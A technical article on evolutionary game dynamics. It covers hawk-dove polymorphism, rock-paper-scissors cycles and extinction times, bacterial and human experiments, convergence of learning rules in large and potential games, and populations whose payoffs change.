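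Simulation studies often run for 10,000 generations, average the level of cooperation over the next 1,000 and report the result as stable. Cheng and colleagues warn that this level may be only a quasi-equilibrium that would eventually disappear. The quasi-equilibrium is still more useful to know than the eventual equilibrium if the payoffs will change within a few thousand generations.

### A mixed population or mixed individuals

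Half of all moves in a population can be hawkish either because half the animals always play hawk or because every animal plays hawk half the time. The ordinary replicator equation doesn't distinguish between these cases. Some theorists had argued that chance would favour the second case, and that in large populations it would almost always win. In earlier simulations, it won often but not always. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explain why in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*.

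The model follows K animals of three types: hawks, doves and mixers, who play hawk with probability V/C. Selection quickly brings the average share of hawkish moves to V/C. At that average all three types earn the same, so selection has almost no further effect. Many combinations of the types give this average, and chance moves the population slowly among them. After a time of order K generations, the population has lost either the mixers or both the hawks and the doves. A diffusion approximation is adequate for this stage because the population can move among these combinations without going against strong selection.

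If half of all moves are hawkish and the three types start in equal numbers, Nunn and colleagues' formula gives the mixers a 51% chance of taking over. Without selection, the chance would be one third. Neither figure depends on K, so a larger population doesn't make a takeover by mixers certain. If the mixers disappear first, hawks and doves remain, and the time until one of them dies out is of order exp(K).

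The paper extends this to animals that play hawk with any fixed probability. Two types whose probabilities are on opposite sides of V/C coexist for a time of order exp(K), because each does better when rare. If a third type joins them, one of the two types on the same side of V/C disappears after a time of order K. If new types appear often enough to arrive while two types coexist, but rarely enough that each contest among three types ends before the next arrival, the population usually contains one or two types and never more than three.

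Over many such contests, the outcome depends on whether some types play hawk more often than V/C while others play it less often. If all types play hawk less often than V/C, selection moves them towards V/C, and the typical remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. If some animals always play hawk, the selection moving the others towards V/C no longer strengthens as the population grows. Large differences between individuals can then persist in a population of any size, although the average behaviour stays at the value the replicator equation predicts.

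## Rock-paper-scissors: populations that keep cycling

In the hawk-dove game, selection pushes a population towards one mixture of strategies, and only chance disturbs it. When three strategies beat each other in a circle, selection itself can keep the mixture changing. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2008) describes a lizard species whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males hold large territories with several females. Yellow-striped males defend no territory and sneak in to mate, which works well against orange males. Blue-throated males guard a territory just large enough for one female, which keeps the sneakers out. Once sneakers are rare, holding a large territory is an advantage again.

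The children's game has the same structure. Let a win earn w, a loss cost l and a tie earn nothing. The payoffs to the player in the row are:

| | Other plays rock | Other plays paper | Other plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −l |
| Scissors | −l | w | 0 |

Suppose a win earns w, a loss earns −l and a tie earns 0. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population are x, y and z, rock earns wz − ly on average, paper earns wx − lz, and scissors earns wy − lx. The only Nash equilibrium is a third of each.

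### A quantity that selection leaves unchanged

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. Adding this up for the three strategies gives

d/dt ln(xyz) = (w − l) · [1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)]

The bracket is zero at the equal mixture and positive everywhere else, so the sign of w − l determines whether the product xyz rises, falls or stays constant. In the zero-sum game, where w = l, xyz never changes. It is 1/27 at the equal mixture and zero if a strategy is missing. A population that starts with all three strategies in unequal shares therefore can't reach the equilibrium or lose a strategy, and it repeats the same cycle forever.

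Suppose w = l = 0.1 and the population starts with 80% rock and 10% each of paper and scissors. Each strategy's share then swings between 3.4% and 80%, and one loop takes about 149 generations. Loops close to the equilibrium take about 109 generations. In an environment that lasts fifty generations, an observer would see less than half a loop and could easily mistake it for a trend towards an endpoint.

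Small errors in the starting point don't fade either. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) finds that a cluster of starting points in the zero-sum game keeps its volume, in suitable coordinates, but stretches into a spiral because some loops take longer than others. With the payoffs above, if one population starts near the equilibrium and another starts at the same phase on the 80% loop, they are half a cycle apart after about 200 generations.

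If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product rises and the population spirals in to the equal mixture, which is then evolutionarily stable. With w = 0.12 and l = 0.1, a population near the equilibrium gets 28% closer on each turn of about 99 generations, so it needs seven turns to cut its distance to a tenth. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. Claussen and Traulsen's intuition is that when losses are large, it is better to play what the majority plays and settle for ties.

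### Each stay longer than the last

Far out on the spiral, nearly everyone plays the same strategy for long periods. Suppose it is rock. Rock players mostly tie with each other and earn about zero. Paper earns about w, so its share grows at rate w, while scissors earns about −l, so its share shrinks at rate l. If the population stays near rock for T generations, scissors falls to a share of about e^(−lT).

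Then paper takes over, and scissors starts to grow. It grows at rate w from a share of e^(−lT), so it needs lT/w generations to become common again. That is how long the population stays near paper, and so

next stay ≈ (l/w) × this stay

With w = 0.1 and l = 0.12, the ratio l/w is 1.2, so each stay near a strategy is 20% longer than the one before. If one stay lasts 50 generations, the stay 20 passages later lasts about 1,900, because 1.2^20 is about 38. Each stay lasts about a fifth as long as all the previous ones together, so a population that has cycled for 10,000 generations will spend roughly the next 2,000 near one strategy.

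Mathematicians call the path that the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle, a loop connecting several resting points that each attract from one direction and repel in another. Such a cycle doesn't require symmetric payoffs. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) finds one among three strategies and gives a separate ratio for each passage, between the rate of decline at one resting point and the rate of growth at the next. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) models trust between investors and trustees and finds a cycle of four resting points. The time spent at each point grows by a fixed factor per circuit, while the time spent moving between points stays about the same.

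Rock isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to paper would earn more. But someone who watched only one of the long stays would call it an equilibrium, since more than 99% of the population plays rock for hundreds of generations. An experimenter could tell the difference by adding paper players. If they start at 1% of the population and w = 0.1, they reach half of it in about 46 generations. If rock were evolutionarily stable, they would die out instead.

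The stays can't lengthen forever in practice. By the end of the 1,900-generation stay, the rarest strategy would have a share of about 10^−100, which is less than one individual in any real population. Mutation also limits the stays, because it keeps adding players to rare strategies. If one player in a million mutates to each of the other strategies every generation, the stays stop lengthening at about 110 generations, and the population repeats a cycle of fixed size. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) also finds a stable cycle of this kind when the mixed equilibrium is unstable.

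### Selection in rounds

Closed loops depend on selection acting continuously. Suppose instead that selection acts once per generation, multiplying each strategy's share by one plus its payoff. In the zero-sum game, the average payoff is zero, and the three strategies' payoffs, a, b and c, add up to zero. Each generation therefore multiplies xyz by (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c). This product is less than one unless all three payoffs are zero, so the population moves outwards every generation.

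The stays also lengthen. Near rock with w = l = 0.1, paper grows by 10% per round and scissors shrinks by 10%. On a logarithmic scale, paper grows by 0.095 and scissors shrinks by 0.105, so each stay is about 11% longer than the last. With payoffs of 0.01, each stay would be only 1% longer. A zero-sum game played in rounds thus behaves like a continuous game in which losses are slightly larger than wins.

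The effect of moving to rounds also depends on the copying rule. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules that all turn into the replicator equation when the steps are small. The first is the rule just described, in which types reproduce according to their payoffs. In the second, each person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen person and imitates them with a probability proportional to the difference. The third is exponential weights, a learning algorithm that multiplies each strategy's weight by the exponential of its payoff.

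The rules behave differently in two-choice games like hawk-dove, where the replicator equation leads to a stable mixture. The reproduction rule still reaches the mixture at any step size. Imitation can converge, become unstable or turn chaotic, depending on the payoffs and the step size. Exponential weights always becomes unstable if the step is large enough, and it becomes chaotic unless the gains from leaving the more crowded choice are the same on both sides. Chaos here means that the paths from any two starting points in some large set come arbitrarily close and drift apart again infinitely often.

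The cause is overshooting. Suppose players in the hawk-dove game with the earlier payoffs use exponential weights, and each round applies δ generations' worth of selection. Each round then multiplies a small deviation from the even mixture by 1 − δ/4. If δ is above 8, the deviation changes sign and grows every round, because too many players leave the crowded strategy at once.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite work showing that a broad family of learning algorithms, including exponential weights, is unstable and chaotic in zero-sum games when the step size is constant. So a forecaster who uses the replicator equation for a population that changes in large steps may get the pattern of change wrong as well as its timing.

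### What a time average hides

In the zero-sum game, the logarithm of rock's share changes at rate w(z − y). Over a full loop it returns to its starting value, so z − y must average zero. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average share, and by the same argument rock does too. The population that starts with 80% rock averages exactly a third of each, although the three shares are never all equal.

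Play can therefore converge to the Nash equilibrium on average even when the population itself gets no closer to it. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, point out that such results support claims about a long history taken as a whole, but not about the population at any particular time. An average over many separate populations could stand in for an average over time only if the populations happened to be spread suitably around the loop. If they all started at the same point, they might all be near rock at once.

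On an outward spiral, even the average does not settle, because the latest stay near one strategy is always a fixed fraction of the whole history. With l/w = 1.2, the average at the end of a long stay near rock is about 40% rock, 33% scissors and 27% paper. At the end of the next stay, paper is at about 40%. The average keeps moving around a triangle. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) credits the proof to Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, who named the path the Shapley triangle after the economist who first showed that learning in a game can cycle. A population can therefore average close to a third of each strategy while being almost entirely rock, then paper, then scissors.

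Some averages are still informative. In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, the average shares never converge, but the average payoff does. Someone could use the average payoff to estimate the population's total earnings over a long period, but not to predict what the population will be doing on a given date.

### How long all three strategies survive

In a finite population, chance moves the population from one loop to another until a strategy dies out. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, study this in the zero-sum game. Two randomly chosen individuals meet, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. The probability that a strategy has died out by generation t depends only on t/N, where N is the population size. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of several population sizes, and the results fell on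 a single curve when plotted against t/N. They calculate that the first extinction takes about 0.62N generations on average. A second strategy soon dies out too, because one of the two survivors always beats the other.

Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, show how xyz, the product of the three shares, decays in a finite population. Selection conserves the product, but when one individual replaces another, one share rises and another falls, which lowers the product on average. It shrinks by a fraction 3/N per generation, so it halves about every 0.23N generations. In a large population, the shares complete a loop much faster than the product decays, so Dobrinevski and Frey average over the loop and treat the product as a single slowly drifting number. The extinction times they calculate agree closely with simulations of 1,500 individuals.

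The strength of selection doesn't affect the mean extinction time in the zero-sum game. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated three copying rules at different selection strengths and found a mean of about 0.54N generations in every case. Selection only moves the population around the cycle, so it doesn't protect a strategy that is close to dying out.

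When the population spirals inwards, selection protects rare strategies, but only if the population is large enough. Claussen and Traulsen estimate the size above which selection outweighs chance on average. When individuals compare themselves in pairs, this size is about 21/(w − l), or 1,050 individuals if w = 0.12 and l = 0.1. Above that size, the time to extinction grows exponentially with N, as it does for the hawk-dove mixture.

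On an outward spiral, selection and chance both push towards extinction. Once the population is far out, a strategy dies out when its share falls to about 1/N during a stay, which happens when the stay reaches ln(N)/l generations. All the stays up to then add up to a fixed multiple of the last one, so the total time grows only in proportion to ln N. Dobrinevski and Frey give the same rule for unstable mixtures. Schütt and Claussen instead suggest that the time is still proportional to N, based on one of their approximations and the minimum number of steps to extinction. But that minimum is only a third of a generation, so it doesn't rule out logarithmic growth.

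The difference is small in a population of a few hundred with weak selection, but it becomes enormous in large ones:

| Game | Time to the first extinction | With a million individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inward, w = 0.12 and l = 0.1 | grows exponentially with N | practically never |
| Zero-sum | about 0.54N | 540,000 generations |
| Outward, w = 0.1 and l = 0.12 | grows like ln N | roughly 2,000 generations |

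Zero-sum games are therefore a poor guide to cyclic games in general. Changing one payoff by 20% either cuts the extinction time from hundreds of thousands of generations to a few thousand or effectively prevents extinction.

### Bacteria in a flask

In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, Kerr, Riley and colleagues tested a cyclic game with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin and is immune to it, a second is sensitive to the toxin, and a third is resistant but doesn't make it. The toxin kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producer's growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance interferes with functions such as taking up nutrients.

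Reichenbach and colleagues recount that when the strains grew well mixed in a flask, two of them died out. Toma reports in *The diversity game* that the resistant strain survived. We would expect this if the toxin wiped out the sensitive bacteria first, since no other strain could displace the resistant one.

Reichenbach and colleagues say their model agrees qualitatively with this result, but the timing suggests another explanation. In a zero-sum game, even a million bacteria would take 540,000 generations to lose a strain by chance, yet the strains in the flask disappeared after a short time. Claussen and Traulsen infer from this that the bacteria play an outward game. Measurements indicate that the lizards play an inward game, which could keep all three types of male in a large population even if they mixed freely.

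The bacteria did coexist when they dispersed and interacted only locally. But real bacteria also swim and tumble, as Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey note in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (2007), which raises the question of how much bacteria can move and still coexist.

### People playing for money

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) looked for cycles in human play. They ran 11 sessions, each with eight students and 25 three-minute periods. Players earned money according to how well their choices did against the group's average mixture, and a coloured map on the screen showed which choices currently paid best. In some periods players could change their choices at any moment, either instantly or gradually, and in others they chose once every nine seconds.

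The main comparison was between two games with the same Nash equilibrium, in which players choose rock and paper 25% of the time each and scissors 50%. In the stable game, a win raised a player's payoff above the tie payoff by five times as much as the corresponding loss lowered it. In the unstable game, a loss lowered the payoff by five times as much as the corresponding win raised it.

The unstable game produced clear cycles when players could change strategy at any moment, with about ten in a typical three-minute period when changes were gradual. In a version of the game with the direction of dominance reversed, the cycles also reversed. Theory predicts that cycles die out in the stable game. They were smaller there but persisted, and even in later periods the group stayed about 0.1 away from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues offer overshooting as one explanation, since cycles can persist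 in a stable game if players adjust in large enough steps.

In the stable game with nine-second rounds, they found no consistent direction of rotation. Earlier experiments that used rounds had also reported no cycles. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) claims that significant cycles appear in all the treatments with rounds once two errors in the counting method are corrected. Experiments with rounds may therefore have shown no cycles partly because of how researchers looked for them.

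The replicator equation predicts that groups in the unstable game will spiral out until nearly everyone makes the same choice. Cason and colleagues observed much smaller cycles. Their players could switch to any strategy whenever the map showed that it would earn them more, without finding someone to copy, so a rare strategy could return at once. If players always move towards the best reply to the current mixture, theory predicts a cycle of fixed size around the Shapley triangle. The observed cycles were also smaller than this one, which is consistent with players choosing the best reply imprecisely.

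The average around this triangle gives a prediction that differs from the Nash equilibrium:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Average around the triangle, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Observed, unstable game, instant changes | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |
| Observed, unstable game, gradual changes | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
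| Observed, stable game, instant changes | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 47.6 |
| Observed, stable game, gradual changes | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |

Statistical tests rejected the Nash shares in every treatment, though the average shares were never very far from them. In the unstable games, the average shares always deviated from Nash toward the triangle's average, and the tests rejected that prediction in only two of five treatments. Cycling also raised players' earnings above the equilibrium payoff in those games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes how the field has come to treat cycles as a basic outcome of learning rather than a failure to converge.

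## Games with many strategies: how often and how fast play settles

Three strategies are enough to keep a population cycling, and many real contests have far more. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) compares tic-tac-toe, which has 765 possible positions, with chess, which has about 10^47. Children quickly find the equilibrium of tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows the equilibrium of chess.

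Researchers have tested in two main ways whether results from small games carry over to large ones. Some generate large games at random and record how often play settles. Others prove how slow a learning rule can be in the worst case. Their findings can differ greatly, because a rule that fails badly on one game may still work on most.

### How often best replies go round in circles

A player's best reply is the move that earns her the most against her opponent's move. If two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, they end up either in a loop or at a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. Such a pair is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

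Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated how common loops are when payoffs are random. If each player has N moves and the players' payoffs are uncorrelated, any given pair of moves is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/N². There are N² pairs, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. But the average number of moves that belong to loops grows roughly in proportion to √N. The table shows the results of their counting method for four sizes of game.

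| Moves per player | Games with no loops | Games with no pure equilibrium | Average number of each player's moves in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 13% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 39% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 16% | 36% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5% | 36% | 7.7 |

Loops are even more common in competitive games, where what is good for one player tends to be bad for the other. With ten moves and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no loops. A positive correlation makes loops rarer.

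Few people simply reply to the last move, so Pangallo and colleagues tested six more realistic learning rules. One was fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the average of her opponent's past moves. Another was the replicator equation with a separate population for each role. The others were a form of reinforcement learning and three versions of experience-weighted attraction, a flexible rule that fits experimental data well. The researchers generated 1,000 games with 20 possible moves for each player and ran each rule from 100 starting points in each game.

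The number of moves in a game's loops, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria, predicted how often play failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75 for every rule. This prediction is reliable only on average across many games. Play sometimes failed to settle in games without loops, and fictitious play sometimes settled at a mixed equilibrium in games with no pure one.

A run counts as failing to settle if it had not settled by the end of the simulation, which was 500 rounds for the main version of experience-weighted attraction and 5,000 for fictitious play. Some of these runs might therefore have settled with more rounds. That possibility hardly matters for a forecast about an environment that lasts fifty rounds.

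A more important question is whether real games resemble random ones. Games without loops are rare among random games with many moves, but coordination games have none. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work in ecology, which showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists had to ask how they differ from random ones. Pangallo and colleagues say that anyone who expects complicated, competitive games to reach equilibrium should likewise explain why those games lack loops.

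### Memory and chaos

Galla and Farmer studied what play looks like when it doesn't settle. In their version of experience-weighted attraction, each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mixture

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). A larger α means a shorter memory, and a larger β means a stronger response to differences in score. With α = 0, the rule corresponds to the replicator equation.

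In simulations of random games with 50 moves per player, play tended to settle when memory was short and the game was close to zero-sum, but tended not to when memory was long and the players' payoffs were uncorrelated. In the second case, the strategies often changed chaotically. A move would dominate in short bursts and then become extremely rare, with a probability as low as 10^−72 in one example. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly came to rest, so even a long record of irregular play doesn't prove that play will never settle.

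Play that settles under this rule may still be far from a Nash equilibrium. Once the scores stop changing, each move's score is its payoff divided by α, so the player weights her moves by e^((β/α) × payoff). If β/α is small, she plays every move with nearly equal probability.

Pangallo and colleagues found that competition makes play less likely to settle, while Galla and Farmer found the most stable play near the zero-sum case. Short memories may explain this apparent disagreement. Players with short memories respond weakly to payoffs, so they can settle on a mixture of moves even in a game full of loops.

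Galla and Farmer conjecture that when the chaos involves many strategies at once, no learning rule could do much better, because predicting an opponent from past play would take an unreasonable amount of data. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the simulations beyond two players and finds that complex dynamics become more likely as players are added.

### What a learning rule can guarantee

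A learning rule is uncoupled if the way each player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their actions. Most of the rules discussed so far are uncoupled, including the replicator equation.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for every uncoupled dynamic, there is a game in which it isn't guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even among games with only one equilibrium. That game may differ from one dynamic to another, and the theorem doesn't show that any dynamic fails in most games.

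Players can partly overcome this limit by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that an uncoupled procedure of this kind can reach a pure equilibrium with certainty whenever one exists. But Arieli and Young point out that such procedures are usually very slow, because they keep searching the whole space of strategies. Twenty players with two moves each have about a million combinations of moves, and every additional player doubles the number.

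Simpler rules can't guarantee success on every game, but they may succeed on most. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) prove that among games with a pure equilibrium and no ties between payoffs, all but a small fraction are connected when there are many players relative to the number of moves. In a connected game, players can reach any pure equilibrium through some sequence of best replies, starting from any combination of moves that isn't already a pure equilibrium.

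Extra players help play settle because they provide ways out of loops. In a two-player loop, the player who has just moved is already playing her best reply, so only the other wants to change. With more players, several may want to change at once. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the group eventually takes a way out.

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) keeps the number of players fixed and lets the number of moves grow. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are connected then approaches a limit below 100%, so adding moves doesn't help in the same way as adding players. Neither result bounds the time to reach equilibrium, since a path can exist and still take very long to find.

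Hart and Mansour prove in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that if each player initially knows only her own payoffs, then in the worst case the number of bits the players must exchange to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. This holds for both pure and mixed equilibria. Each round of play reveals only one move per player, so the number of rounds needed to reach equilibrium must also grow exponentially.

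The games behind this result become more complicated as players are added. With twenty players and two moves each, one player's payoff table has about a million entries. The stag hunts in the earlier sections avoid this problem because a hunter's payoff depends only on how many others hunt stag. This problem therefore does not necessarily slow down a large population.

Players need much less communication to reach a correlated equilibrium, and the amount grows only polynomially with the number of players. In this kind of equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends a move to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Under many learning rules, the time average of play converges to a still weaker kind, coarse correlated equilibrium. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues warn that this convergence may tell us little, because in some games a coarse correlated equilibrium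 can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies.

### Potential games, where improvements add up

Loops of improving moves are impossible in potential games. A potential game has a single quantity Φ, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever she alone switches strategy. Every switch that benefits the player who makes it therefore raises Φ, so play can't return to an earlier state. In the simplest case, everyone receives the same payoff, and that payoff serves as the potential.

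This also limits how long play can take to settle. Suppose players switch one at a time, and only when they gain at least ε. If Φ can rise by at most V, then after at most V/ε switches play reaches an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain ε by switching. If V = 10 and ε = 0.1, that takes at most 100 switches, whether each player has four strategies or four thousand. But the bound covers only switches, and a player with four thousand strategies may need to try many before finding one that helps.

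The learning rule matters even in these games. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, study fictitious play between two players who always receive the same payoff. Earlier theorems guarantee that their average play converges to an equilibrium, but don't say how long this takes. Panageas and colleagues construct a family of games in which the time grows faster than exponentially with the number of moves. The four-move version has these payoffs:

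| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start at the bottom left, where both earn 1. If they take turns choosing best replies, they follow the numbers in order and reach the equilibrium at 7 after six switches.

Under fictitious play, the players follow the same path, but each replies to the average of all her opponent's past moves. When a better move becomes available, she keeps playing her old one until its lead from past rounds is gone. Assuming that players keep their current move in a tie, we find that they earn 3 for 7 rounds, then 4 for 28, 5 for 141 and 6 for 846. Each stage lasts longer because there are more past rounds to outweigh.

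| Moves per player | Switches when players take turns | Round in which fictitious play first reaches the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,026 |
| 6 | 10 | about 4.7 million |
| 8 | 14 | about 110 billion |

If players instead switch as soon as a new move ties with their current one, fictitious play reaches the equilibrium in round 553 with four moves and after about 2.6 million rounds with six. This takes roughly half as long, but the time grows just as steeply with the number of moves, and the theorem holds for any tie-breaking rule. Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't shorten the time much, because every close approximation puts nearly all the weight on the equilibrium moves. Choosing the starting moves at random reduces the lower bound on the expected time only by a factor of n², where n is the number of moves.

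The slowness comes from using fictitious play in this particular game, since players using simple best replies solve the same game almost at once. The theorem doesn't establish how long fictitious play takes in a typical potential game. Panageas and colleagues cite work in which it needs only polynomially many rounds when all payoffs off the diagonal of the table are zero and players break ties by a fixed rule.

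### A test that certifies convergence

A forecaster usually cares about one game and one starting point rather than an average over random games or a worst case. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for this situation, using the payoffs and the current share of each strategy in two populations that play against each other. If the starting point passes, the populations are certain to converge to a chosen pure equilibrium, but they may still converge there if it fails.

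For example, suppose both populations in the first section's stag hunt start with 70% stag hunters. As long as neither share falls, hunting stag earns at least 5 × 0.7 − 3 = 0.5 more than hunting hare in both populations. Both shares therefore keep rising, and the log-odds of stag grow by at least 0.5 per generation. The log-odds have to rise from 0.85 to 4.6 for the shares to reach 99%, which takes at most 7.5 generations. It actually takes 2.7, because the advantage grows as stag hunting spreads.

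Hirota extends this reasoning to any number of strategies by calculating the smallest advantage the target strategy could have over each alternative. If this advantage is positive in both populations, the test gives an upper bound on the convergence time. A more sensitive version also lets a strong position in one population make up for a weak one in the other. In one example with four strategies, the target starts at 10% in the first population and 96% in the second. Its share of the second population falls at first, but the test correctly shows that it will take over both.

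With two strategies in a coordination game, the sensitive version identifies the entire basin of attraction. It covers much less as strategies are added. For each number of strategies, Hirota generated 100 random games with a pure equilibrium and tried 2,000 starting points in each:

| Strategies | Starts that reach the target | Certified, with a time bound | Certified by the most sensitive version | Unresolved after 1,000 generations |
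|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 62.6% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 13.1% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 30.2% |

With six strategies, more than half of the starting points still lead to the target, but the test can certify this in advance for almost none of them. From another 30%, play has reached no clear outcome after 1,000 generations, because it either cycles or moves very slowly.

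The test is more useful if a forecaster can repeat it as the populations change, because every population that converges to the target eventually passes. Hirota measured how long this takes in a second set of simulations, counting only runs that came within 400 generations to the region where a time bound holds. The median time was 6 generations with three strategies, 17 with four, 31 with five and 49 with six. With four to six strategies, populations passed the most sensitive version of the test about 60% sooner.

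Payoffs in these games ranged from 0 to 1, so selection was strong. If payoffs were a hundredth as large, the median time for games with six strategies would be about 4,900 generations. At that point the populations would be close enough to equilibrium for a time bound to apply, but they would not have finished converging.

### When extra choices slow everyone down

Anderson (2025), in *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games*, describes one way that adding strategies can slow a population down. Suppose the population converges to an equilibrium no matter how many strategies the game has. Anderson calls the game choice-mobile if the population converges at or above some minimum speed that doesn't depend on the number of strategies. Otherwise, the game has choice paralysis.

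His example is a game in which rarer strategies earn more: each strategy's payoff is minus its share of the population. Under the replicator equation, the population converges to equal shares. With n strategies, each share is around 1/n, so the differences between payoffs are also around 1/n. If half the strategies together start with 75% of the population, spread evenly among them, their combined share takes about 3.4n generations to fall to 51%, which is 34 generations with ten strategies and about 3,400 with a thousand. In the limit of a population spread smoothly over infinitely many strategies, no strategy has a positive share, so all payoffs are zero and the population never changes.

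The paralysis occurs because payoff differences shrink as strategies are added. If instead one strategy has a constant advantage and all strategies start with equal shares, extra rivals only lower its starting share, which adds little to the time it needs to take over.

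## Games whose payoffs change before the population settles

The convergence times so far apply only if payoffs stay fixed until the population settles. Suppose that strategy A has an advantage of 0.05 over strategy B for 20 generations, then B has the same advantage over A for 20 generations, and so on. The log-odds of A rise by 0.05 × 20 = 1 and then fall by 1, so a population that starts with 50% A moves between 50% and 73%. Reaching 99% would take 92 generations of constant advantage, so the population never comes near the equilibrium of either period.

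The starting mix continues to affect the population, because the log-odds of A always equal their starting value plus the sum of A's payoff advantages since then. A population that starts with 1% A moves between 1% and 2.7% under the same payoffs.

### Slow, comparable and fast change

Making each period longer does not let the population keep up. If the periods last 400 generations, the log-odds of A rise from 0 to 20 while A is better, then take all of the next 400 generations to fall back to 0, so A stays in the majority throughout the period in which B is better. To follow the changes, the population needs something, such as mutation, that stops the losing strategy from becoming too rare.

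The table shows the cycle the population eventually settles into from any starting point, with mutation added at a rate of 0.1% per generation in each direction.

| Generations between changes | Range of A's share | Generations until the better strategy has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38–62% | 10 |
| 100 | 8–92% | 46 |
| 400 | 2–98% | 65 |
| 2,000 | 2–98% | 65 |

When payoffs change much more slowly than selection acts, the population tracks the current equilibrium with a lag. The lag here is 65 generations, so the majority plays the worse strategy 16% of the time if payoffs change every 400 generations, but 3% of the time if they change every 2,000. Making mutation ten times rarer adds about 45 generations to the lag, because the newly favoured strategy starts from a lower share.

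A population can also lag behind an equilibrium that moves gradually. If the equilibrium share moves by v per generation and selection closes a fraction r of the gap, the gap grows by v and shrinks by r times its size each generation, so it settles at v/r. In a hawk-dove game with a tenth of the earlier payoffs, r is about 0.025 near an even mixture. If the resource gains value so that the equilibrium share of hawks rises by one percentage point every ten generations, the population's share settles about four points behind, where the equilibrium was about 40 generations earlier.

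When payoffs change about as fast as the population does, the current payoffs aren't enough to predict where the population is heading. For example, suppose a population playing the weak version of the stag hunt starts with 70% stag hunters, above the tipping point of 60%. A shortage of stags then gives hare hunting an advantage of 0.02, whatever the other players do. If the shortage lasts 20 generations, the share of stag hunters falls to 61% and recovers when the old payoffs return. If it lasts 25 generations, the share falls to 58.6%, which is below the tipping point, so the population moves to the hare convention even after the old payoffs return. The decline is slow at first, taking about 160 generations to go from 58.6% to 50%.

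When payoffs change much faster than selection shifts the population, the population responds to their average. If A's advantage alternates between 0.05 and −0.03 every 20 generations, its log-odds rise by 1 and fall by 0.6 in each 40-generation cycle. The net gain averages 0.01 per generation, so A takes about 919 generations to grow from 1% to 99%, as it would with a constant advantage of 0.01.

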